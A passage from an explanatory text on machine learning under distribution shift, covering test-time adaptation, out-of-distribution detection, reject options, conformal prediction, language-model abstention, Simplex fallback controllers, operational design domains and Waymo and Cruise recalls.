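The method also requires that the new data contain only known classes and that the symptoms of each class stay the same. Suppose the prevalence is still 1%, but hay fever doubles the false alarm rate to 10%. The test then flags 10.8% of patients, and the formula reports a prevalence of 6.8%. The unlabelled results can't be used to distinguish hay fever from a real outbreak, so somebody has to examine a few patients.

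### Models that adjust themselves

Unlike weighting, test-time adaptation doesn't need the old training data or time to retrain, because the model adjusts itself to unlabelled inputs as they arrive. AIhub's *Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift* (2020) explains why this can work, using the example of a handwritten character that might be a "2" or an "a". If the same person writes other 2s without loops, a looped character is more likely to be an "a", and the model can learn this without labels.

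The simplest version changes only how a network scales its internal signals. Many networks subtract an average from each signal and divide by its spread, using values from training. In fog or darkness those values are wrong, so the method replaces them with values from the current batch of pictures. A well-known method called TENT goes further and also adjusts a small set of parameters to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions,

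H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. A prediction of 60% "obstacle" and 40% "clear" has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has 0.33. Lower entropy means more confidence. TENT has no way of knowing which answer is right, so it can turn a mistaken 60% into a mistaken 90%.

Adapting to data from the new conditions helps a great deal on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested a network on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five levels of severity, with 10,000 pictures for each of the 75 combinations. The table gives average accuracy for three of the five levels.

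| Severity | No adaptation | New scaling only | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 (worst) | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Across all conditions, TENT gained 13.3 points, 12.2 of which came from new scaling alone. A third method, EATA, skips pictures on which the model is unsure. This filter is meant to make learning safer, but it left the model little to learn from, and EATA's results differed from those of new scaling by only 0.09 points on average.

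Each method did worse than the unadapted network on six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild, such as slight fog or a small change in brightness, and the original network was already right at least 90% of the time on them. TENT added 28 points under noise but only 5 under weather effects such as snow and fog. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute the smaller gain to the network already performing fairly well in weather.

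### When adaptation makes a model worse

Long use is a harder test than a single condition. Many methods work with two copies of a network, a student that learns and a teacher whose predictions it learns from. After each batch the teacher's parameters θᵗ move slightly towards the student's parameters θˢ:

θᵗ ← β θᵗ + (1 − β) θˢ, usually with β = 0.999.

Developers expected this slow average to keep errors from building up. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) showed that it only delays this buildup. The researchers ran a standard sequence of damaged photographs once, as is usual, and then twenty times over. The average accuracies below are for one common way of training the student.

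| Teacher | One pass | Twenty passes |
|---|---|---|
| None (no adaptation) | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Slowly updated | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Frozen | 28.8% | 31.3% |

A developer who looked only at the first column would have deployed a method that eventually does less than half as well as not adapting the network. On another long benchmark, adaptation gave 1.6% accuracy with a slowly updated teacher and 27.2% with a frozen one, compared with 16.8% for no adaptation.

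The cause is a feedback loop. The student trains on the teacher's mistakes, the student's parameters are averaged into the teacher, and the teacher then makes more mistakes. The original network's direct share in the teacher also shrinks. After n steps it is βⁿ, which for β = 0.999 is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. Setting β to 1 freezes the teacher and breaks the loop. In one test, a teacher that updated more slowly, with β = 0.9999, beat the frozen one over twenty passes but did far worse over a hundred. The best setting depends on how long the system will run, which developers may not know.

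Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse over a stream of 256 batches. This does not contradict the decline that Sójka and colleagues found, because the two studies tested different methods and the decline began only after two or three passes through the whole sequence.

*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) notes that good results for adaptation often come from mild tests, in which every batch has one type of shift and a well-shuffled mix of labels. Mixed shifts, small batches and unbalanced labels make adaptation fail, and a few noisy inputs that cause large changes to the parameters can lead to collapse. Ordinary driving has several of these features, since a car on an empty motorway may encounter only clear road for ten minutes and then enter a tunnel.

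Batches also take time to collect. Guha Majumdar and Saha used batches of 200 pictures in their main test. If a system collected one picture every tenth of a second, a batch would take 20 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h would travel about 550 metres in that time.

Success on damaged photographs also does not carry over to other shifts. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) compared methods on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, and found that no method was best in all conditions. Methods that adjust a network's scaling did well on damaged pictures and less well on natural changes. A finding in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) may matter more for safety. Under TENT, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy widened as the damage became more severe. The adapted model's confidence is therefore least informative under severe damage, when it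 is most needed to judge whether the model can be trusted.

### Retraining, and the data a model makes for itself

If the correct answers have changed, or the conditions are entirely new, developers need new labels. For gradual change, *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends training the existing network for a few more steps on new data, and gives the example of a traffic camera whose lens slowly wears. For model A, a winter of labelled pictures would make snow an ordinary part of the training data.

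The model may influence which pictures the manufacturer collects for retraining. Suppose the cars send in a picture for labelling only when model A reports an obstacle, and in snow it misses half of them. Of 100 obstacles, the manufacturer receives pictures of only the 50 that model A found. Its miss rate in the new data is therefore zero, and retraining on that data teaches it nothing about the other 50. A lender has the same problem when it learns about repayment only from people whose loans its model approved. The manufacturer can avoid this problem by also labelling a random sample of pictures, whatever the model reported, but missed obstacles will be rare in such a sample, so labelling enough pictures to find them will be expensive.

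Updating a model can make it worse in some conditions where it used to do well. Medical regulators have had to decide how much updating to allow without a new review. Since 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been developing the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device's AI when it first applies to sell the device. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

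The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. In the 2024 version, the FDA specified that the method should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The FDA also stressed there that the guidance is not binding and that manufacturers may take another approach if it meets the law. Such a plan fits scheduled retraining better than test-time adaptation, in which the network can change after every batch and nobody evaluates each version before patients depend on it.

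The FDA's wider guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life, published in January 2025, is still a draft. Finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to monitor them after sale. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for agencies elsewhere that want to adopt change control plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

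Changes outside an accepted plan can still require a new application. The guidance explains when, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The maker of an eye-disease detector could have planned to retrain it on photographs from poorly lit clinics, but only if someone had thought of such clinics before the device went on sale.

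## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

Drift tests and adaptation need a batch of pictures from the new conditions, but a car entering its first snowy street has only one and must act on it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to tell whether a single input is unlike the training data. A detector computes a score s(x), which should be higher for familiar inputs, and raises an alarm when the score is below a threshold. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the model, which are efficient but share its weaknesses, from separate programs wrapped around it, which are more independent but often work with only one model.

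### Three families of score

Just before its answer, a classifier computes a number ℓ_k for each class k, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j).

One family of scores measures confidence from these outputs. The simplest is the largest probability. Others are the largest logit and the energy score, log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k), which *SABRE* (2026) lists among the standard methods. Suppose model A, the obstacle detector, gives "obstacle" and "clear" logits of 4 and 1 for one picture and 1 and −2 for another. The largest probability is 95% for both pictures, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. The energy score is 4.05 for the first picture and 1.05 for the second, so by this score the second is less familiar.

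Another family measures distance in the network's internal features z, the numbers from which it computes the logits. The Mahalanobis score uses the distance to the nearest class,

D(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average of the features for class c and Σ is their covariance around those averages. A step of 5 adds 25 in a direction where familiar pictures have a standard deviation of 1, but only 1 where it is 5. A simpler score is the distance to the nearest training examples.

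Distance in feature space can be an unreliable sign that a picture belongs to a new class. Dietterich explains that training pulls pictures of known classes outwards from the centre of the space, while most pictures of new classes stay near the centre, so they lie between the known classes rather than beyond them. In a test with 80 known and 20 new classes, two general outlier detectors applied to the features ranked a new picture as more novel than a known one with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.44, no better than guessing. Using the largest logit as the score gave a probability of 0.72.

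The remaining methods model the inputs themselves. A detector can estimate the density p(x) and flag improbable images, or it can compress and rebuild each image and flag those it rebuilds badly. NavLab, a self-driving van from the early 1990s, had a network that produced both a steering angle and a copy of the camera image, and a poor copy was a reason not to trust the angle. Dietterich warns that a network with too much capacity learns to copy any image, familiar or not, and that very few people can get the method to work with deep networks.

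### Thresholds and false alarms

Designers have no sample of the unforeseen, so they usually set the threshold τ on familiar inputs. *MM++* (2026) uses the common rule

P(s(x) ≥ τ | x familiar) = 0.95,

which accepts a false alarm on 5% of familiar inputs. Researchers then report FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass at this threshold. The letters stand for "false positive rate", where a false positive is an unfamiliar input that passes as familiar, the opposite of a false alarm. The other usual measure, AUROC, covers all thresholds at once. It is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

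Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the share of alarms that are false does. Suppose 1 picture in 100 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 80% of those with a 5% false alarm rate. Of 10,000 pictures, 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 80 of them and misses 20. It also raises false alarms on 495 of the 9,900 familiar pictures, so 86% of its 575 alarms are false. If 1 picture in 10 were unfamiliar, only 36% of the alarms would be false. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would, at a 5% rate, produce a false alarm every two seconds on average.

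A looser threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs. On *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million images, a method called GRAM missed 36% of the unfamiliar images most similar to the training data when it accepted 95% of familiar images, and 55% when it accepted 99%. If 100 of every 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, the second setting would produce 99 false alarms and 45 correct ones, so 69% of alarms would still be false.

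### When declining is cheaper than answering

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should use the reject option. Let a right answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1 and passing the case on c. If the best answer is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should decline when

1 − p > c, or p < 1 − c.

If passing a case on costs a tenth of an error, it should decline whenever its confidence is below 90%.

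The same reasoning applies when some errors are worse than others. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to missing an obstacle, 1 to braking for nothing, and 0.5 to declining to answer and slowing down to look again. If the probability of an obstacle is p, the expected losses are 100p for "clear", 1 − p for "obstacle" and 0.5 for declining. The car should treat the road as clear only when p is below 0.5%, brake when p is above 50%, and slow down in between.

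Chow's rule is optimal if p is the true probability, but Varshney objects that a model's confidence means little where there were no training data. Classifiers usually report low confidence near the decision boundary, which is reasonable where training examples are plentiful and the classes overlap. Elsewhere, the assumptions built into the learning method determine where the boundary lies, and therefore how far an input is from it. In a linear classifier, doubling an input's distance from the boundary can raise the confidence from 95% to 99.8%, even if no training example was near that input. Varshney therefore recommends that a person examine every input with a rare combination of features, whatever the model's confidence.

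Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose scoring familiarity and confidence separately and accepting an answer only if both scores pass their thresholds. They count every accepted unfamiliar input as an error. By that count, model A would have an error rate of about 3.9% if 1% of its inputs were unfamiliar and it erred on 2.9% of the rest. The detector from the base-rate example would lower this to 3.1%, assuming its false alarms are unrelated to the model's mistakes. About 293 errors would remain in 10,000 pictures, and 273 of them would be ordinary mistakes on familiar pictures, which the confidence threshold is meant to catch. In the paper's experiments, adding a familiarity score helped considerably with inputs very different from the familiar ones and only marginally with similar ones.

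### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, returns a set of labels instead of one. For a chosen error rate α, the common version works like this:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model did not train on.
2. For each of them, compute 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the model's probability for the correct label.
3. Sort these scores and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
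4. For a new input, return every label whose own score 1 − p̂ is at most q.

With α = 10% and n = 99, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new picture comes from the same distribution as the 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and the set contains the correct label at least that often. This holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model returns larger sets. When model A returns both "obstacle" and "clear", it has in effect declined to answer.

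The guarantee holds on average over all inputs, so a method can meet it and still perform poorly under one condition. Suppose the sets contain the right label for 92% of day pictures and 52% of night pictures. On the usual mix of 95% day and 5% night, they contain the right label exactly 90% of the time. When the owner starts working late shifts and 40% of the pictures are dark, that rate falls to 0.60 × 92% + 0.40 × 52% = 76%, and the method's output does not reveal the drop.

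Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restored the guarantee for a known covariate shift. They weight each reserved example by p_deploy(x) / p_train(x), the same ratio as in importance weighting, and choose q so that the scores up to q account for 90% of the total weight. Night pictures get more weight, so q rises until, for example, the sets contain the correct label for 98% of day pictures and 78% of night pictures, which gives 90% on the new mix.

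The total also includes the new input's own weight, with its score treated as infinite. An input from a region with few training examples has a large weight, which raises q until the set contains every label. For snow the ratio is infinite and the theorem no longer applies, though returning both labels would still be appropriate. In practice designers have to estimate the ratio, and an estimate that is too low for snow would produce a small set with no valid guarantee.

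### Why detection is not learnable in general

Could enough data make a detector reliable? Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), call detection learnable for a class of situations if some algorithm comes as close as desired to the lowest achievable risk in all of them, given enough familiar examples. The algorithm never sees an unfamiliar one. If a share α of later inputs is unfamiliar, the risk is

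R_α = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out,

where R_in is the expected loss on familiar inputs and R_out the expected loss on unfamiliar ones.

They prove that no algorithm achieves this across all situations, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. In the extreme case, the two look exactly alike. If only detection errors count, accepting everything then gives a risk of α, the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, and rejecting everything gives 1 − α. It is best to accept everything if α is 10% and to reject everything if α is 90%. But familiar examples contain no information about α, however many the algorithm has, so either choice has a risk 80 percentage points higher than the best choice in one of the two cases.

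Fang and colleagues also prove that, even without overlap, detection is unlearnable for a broad range of models of limited complexity. Intuitively, a picture missing from the sample may be a rare familiar one or an unfamiliar one, and the sample looks the same either way. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, but this helps little in practice because there are more than 10^24,000 possible grey pictures of just 100 by 100 pixels. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the results to AUROC and concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their theory does allow detection when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style.

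Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find the earlier results too pessimistic. They let the amount of data needed vary from one situation to another, instead of requiring one amount that suffices for all. Even under this weaker standard, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that detection can be learned, which disproves one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures. Detection can be learned if every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every familiar one, because a detector can then accept only inputs within τ of a training example. Such a detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as the training set grows.

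Covering a region ten times as wide as the gap can take an enormous amount of data, on the order of 10^d examples in d dimensions. The gap also has to exist under the distance measure the detector uses. An unfamiliar object on a familiar road may change only a few hundred pixels, while a change in lighting alters all of them.

### Do the scores answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticize the scores used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Confidence measures whether the model is unsure which known label to give, and feature distance measures whether the input's features are unusual. Either score can mislead a designer who wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs may be confident about an aeroplane that happens to have the features it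 uses to tell cats from dogs.

In one experiment, a network learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because nothing in training had required it to separate the two. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence scores can also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones, because models are unsure about photographs that contain several objects. Across 14 image models, confidence scores let through over 60% of unfamiliar images on average at the usual threshold.

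To test whether a better score could help, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. Even this classifier made errors on the harder tests, and no score based on the same features can avoid them. For the largest network, which had trained on internet-scale data, the AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect.

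One usual remedy, training a model to be unsure about a collection of outliers, improved detection on most tests but reduced accuracy on familiar classes by over 10% under changed conditions such as noise. Another, adding an "anything else" class, worked when the later objects resembled the examples in that class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice. Ensembles and other methods for measuring epistemic uncertainty estimate uncertainty about the model's parameters, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate, whether or not unfamiliar inputs exist.

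A related defect of density is that even a perfect model of it is not the best detector for any particular kind of unfamiliar input. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar density scores −2 and 2 as equally suspicious and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A detector that ignores density and scores larger numbers as more suspicious reaches 0.92. But if the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2, the second detector's AUROC would be 0.08, while the density model's would stay at 0.86. The density model is therefore a sensible choice for someone who does not know where the unfamiliar inputs will lie.

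One of their language tests is weaker evidence. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag over 95% of sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so the model may have answered many of those pairs correctly, in which case flagging them would have been of little use.

Poor test design can also make detectors look worse than they are. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 0.326 to a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" class, office memos, was in the training data. Removing the memos and retraining raised the figure to 0.911. But fixing such flaws does not make detection reliable in general. An audit of 24 standard dataset pairs flagged only one as suspicious, and that pair is hard in itself. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier with access to the right labels separated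 familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. This supports Li, Lu and colleagues, since the information was often in the network but a detector without labels had no way to locate it.

### Near and far in recent benchmarks

Benchmarks from 2026 show how much detection depends on the similarity between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) includes results for ImageNet classifiers, including some for ViM, a detection method that combines features and logits. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies models trained on a single domain, where images of a new class may share the camera and visual style of the known classes. The table gives FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts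 as familiar.

| Source | Similar inputs | Very different inputs |
|---|---|---|
| *ICONIC-444*, GRAM | 35.7% | 0.0% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, CLIP | 60.9% | 18.2% |
| *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, ViM | 73.3% | 3.2% |
| *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Mahalanobis | 81.2% | 1.1% |

The rows come from different datasets, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Within each row, the same detector goes from useful or nearly perfect to missing at least a third of unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* calls detection within a single domain largely unsolved. Detection with a road camera is close to this case, because the camera records strange objects through the same lens and against the same asphalt as everything else.

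The best score also depends on the test, so a detector chosen on one kind of image may be the wrong one for another. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), the Mahalanobis score let through 43% of texture images, compared with 61% for the largest probability. On nature photographs, the Mahalanobis score let through 74%, compared with 43% for the largest probability.

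*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compared 21 detectors on a harder benchmark drawn from ImageNet's own validation set. Every combination of network and detector let through at least 64.4% of the unfamiliar images. It also cleaned 11 popular test sets, which lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, so nearly half of the apparent misses on those sets were due to flaws in the test data.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

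Hodge and colleagues reviewed detection for use in safety arguments and found that some authors treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing, even though an autonomous system can handle something new safely. In one of their examples, a ground robot learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Ceiling colour is irrelevant to this task, so the robot should work normally under a black ceiling, but networks are often highly uncertain there. Hodge and colleagues want detectors that respond only to features relevant to the task. Building such detectors requires knowing which features are relevant, and this may be unknown for a new kind of object.

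The reverse error is more dangerous. Two objects with different meanings may have similar shapes or textures, so a detector based on learned features cannot separate them. Hodge and colleagues call closing the gap between near and far detection an open challenge. They mention a result in which CLIP detected similar but unfamiliar images with over 90% accuracy, given only the names of the unfamiliar classes. Such a detector would help with a known hazard that is missing from the training images, such as snow, but not with a hazard that nobody can name.

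They recommend that developers write measurable requirements, such as a maximum rate of false alarms at a stated rate of detection, instead of asking for "a robust detector". For safety, letting few unfamiliar inputs pass matters more than a high AUROC, but too many false alarms slow the system and lead operators to distrust it. An alarm is also useful only if the system has a safe response to it. Very few of the papers they reviewed report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case.

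### Language models that say they do not know

A language model can decline in words, but it first needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a mechanism for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of its features favour declining by default, and features that respond to well-known names suppress those features. When the researchers asked which sport an invented person played, the model responded that it did not know. When they artificially activated the features for a known name, it answered that the person played chess.

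The mechanism measures whether a name is familiar, and a name can be familiar even when the model lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that other people had written. The largest-logit score has a similar weakness. It also responds to familiar features, so it would miss an unfamiliar one, such as wings on an elephant.

Scoring affects how often models decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In Chow's terms, declining then costs as much as an error, so a model should always guess. They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For t = 90% the penalty is 9 points, and guessing pays only if

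p − 9(1 − p) > 0, or p > 90%.

Chow's rule applies here too. Declining scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 10 points less, so the penalty for declining is a tenth of the penalty for an error.

Alongside that work, OpenAI published results for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. Ranking by accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, the averages would be −6.5 and −2.1 points per question, and a model that always declined would beat both. The models were not told about any such penalty, and might have declined more often if they had been.

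Training models to solve harder problems does not automatically make them better at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, with questions that had no known answer, left out necessary information or rested on a false premise. Extra training in reasoning reduced the models' ability to abstain by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. A carefully written instruction helped in practice. Those models date from 2025, but in November 2026 some wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* still came from models that accepted a false premise.

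## Fallback actions and operating limits

A fallback is a simpler or more cautious action that a system takes when its main model may be unreliable. For example, a moving self-driving car still needs a way to choose its next action when a detector flags an unfamiliar image or the model gives no answer. Fallbacks are part of the strategy Varshney calls safe fail. Designers have to prepare them in advance, but they must also work in conditions the designers may not have foreseen.

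### The Simplex design

Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, described a well-known way to combine a capable controller that nobody can verify with a cruder one that engineers can. The Simplex design has four parts:

1. A **complex controller** does the work in normal operation. It may contain a neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
2. A **simple controller** performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe from any state in a known set, the recovery region.
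3. A **monitor** measures the system's state in every control cycle.
4. A **switching rule** gives control to the simple controller before the system can leave the recovery region.

Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can run the fast program first and the slow one on its output. The slow program needs only one pass if the list is already in order, and otherwise corrects it. A further check must confirm that the fast program has not lost or changed any entries. Sha also cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

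Let R be the recovery region, x the current state and u the complex controller's command. Let F(x, u) be the set of states the system could be in one cycle later, allowing for disturbances up to a stated size. The switching rule is

use u if F(x, u) lies entirely within R; otherwise, let the simple controller act.

The safety argument is a proof by induction. The system starts in R. In each cycle, either the check confirms that u keeps it in R, or the simple controller acts and keeps it there. The system therefore never leaves R, however bad the complex controller's commands are. The proof doesn't depend on why a command was bad, so it covers kinds of mistakes that nobody foresaw.

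For the car with model A, the simple controller could just brake. If v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act (including one control cycle) and b the deceleration, the car needs a distance of

v × t + v² / (2b)

to stop. At 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², this is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The rule must therefore switch while the radar still measures at least 50 metres of free road. If it waited until a collision was certain, the simple controller could no longer prevent one.

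On snow the deceleration might be only 2 m/s², and the stopping distance would grow to 110 metres. A rule that still assumed 5 m/s² would switch at 50 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 56 km/h. The proof would still be valid, but one of its premises would be false. Designers could assume 2 m/s² in all weather, but then the car could drive no faster than 47 km/h with 50 metres of free road ahead, even in summer.

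The monitor also needs a reliable measurement of the state. An aircraft can measure its own attitude directly, but a car must infer from its sensors how much free road lies ahead, which is partly model A's job. If model A supplied that distance and labelled a snow-covered lorry "clear road", the rule would never switch to the fallback. A radar avoids this problem, but only while it is not covered by snow.

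An out-of-distribution alarm can also trigger the switch, but false alarms are too frequent for the car to make a full stop at every alarm. With ten pictures a second and a false alarm rate of 5%, the car could wait for five alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would occur about once in four days of continuous driving. But successive pictures are much alike, so false alarms tend to come in runs. The car also travels 10 metres during the wait at 72 km/h. Slowing down at the first alarm may be better. At 36 km/h the car can stop in 15 metres on a dry road, which leaves more time to find out whether the alarm was real.

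Designers also need a rule for returning to normal operation. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, issued a recall in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had switched off its flashing red lights or retracted its stop arm (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

### Judging the whole robot

The Simplex monitor checks the state of the car rather than the accuracy of model A. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue for the same emphasis across robotics. Researchers usually measure how far a model's accuracy falls on unfamiliar data, but a robot uses the model's output in a feedback loop, where some errors matter much more than others. One of their examples is a delivery drone, which might be judged by how well it lands. Mistaking the colour of a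 roof would then be harmless, but misjudging its height could be serious.

Researchers ask whether a robot can use all its sensors to predict, before any failure occurs, that its decisions will turn out badly. In model A's first snow, the camera might report a clear road while the wheels slip and the thermometer shows −3 °C. The software could also respond to the slipping by lowering the deceleration in the switching rule from 5 to 2 m/s².

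Sinha and colleagues distinguish three timescales: single decisions, whole trips, and the repeated retraining of a robot over its life. Inputs within a trip depend on one another, so a robot may need only to be cautious after one foggy image but may have reason to end the trip after ten minutes of fog. They pose research questions and do not test a method. They also acknowledge that provable safety guarantees are virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions, because designers generally can't identify everything in the surroundings that affects a learned component.

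### Operational design domains and minimal-risk stops

Vehicle makers state many of their assumptions as an operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's standard J3016 (2021) defines this as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, including weather, geography, time of day and road features. Model A's manufacturer might specify paved roads, daylight or street lighting, no snow or ice, and a top speed of 60 km/h.

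An ODD lists the conditions in which a system is permitted to operate and excludes everything else, just as the computer access rule quoted in *SoK* denies any access that isn't explicitly permitted. It therefore excludes a volcanic ash cloud even if no engineer thought of one. But an ODD usually describes the surroundings and not every object in them, so a mattress on a dry road at noon is inside model A's ODD even if neither the training data nor the designers' analysis included mattresses.

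The limits also differ in how easily a system can enforce them. A car can use a map to stay off freeways and a clock to avoid driving at night. A limit such as "no closed lanes" requires the car to recognise a closed lane, so it gives little protection if that ability is in doubt.

J3016 also defines the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A system at the standard's Level 3 may ask a person to take over. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the vehicle must reach this condition by itself. If a sudden snow shower takes it outside its ODD, it must do this in weather its designers did not approve for normal driving. Model A's car could use a stored map and a radar to find a hard shoulder in the snow.

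The four approaches need different knowledge in advance:

| Approach | What designers must know | What they need not know |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | How the system moves, the largest disturbances and delays, and how to measure its state | How the complex controller may fail |
| System-level monitoring | Which outcomes count as failures, and which signals precede them | Every kind of unfamiliar input |
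| ODD | Where the system works, and how to tell when it leaves those conditions | Everything that lies outside them |
| Minimal-risk stop | Where stopping is safe, and how to get there without the main model | Why the trip has to end |

### When stopping does harm

A stopped car can be hit from behind, and a hovering drone will eventually run out of battery. Pulling over can also cause harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. According to the recall report that Cruise filed the next month, the car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was. The car dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise's designers had intended the manoeuvre to reduce risk, but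 it relied on the software correctly identifying what had just happened.

Asking a person for help can fail when many vehicles do it at once. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated them as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. Waymo later wrote that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a spike in requests caused delays, and some waiting cars added to the congestion. A remote team staffed for ordinary days may be too small for an event that affects the whole fleet.

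### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo reported these events to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The recall was a software update, since Waymo owns the cars.

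According to the report, the May events may have occurred because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A detector for unfamiliar images might help with the recognition failure, but not with misplaced priorities.

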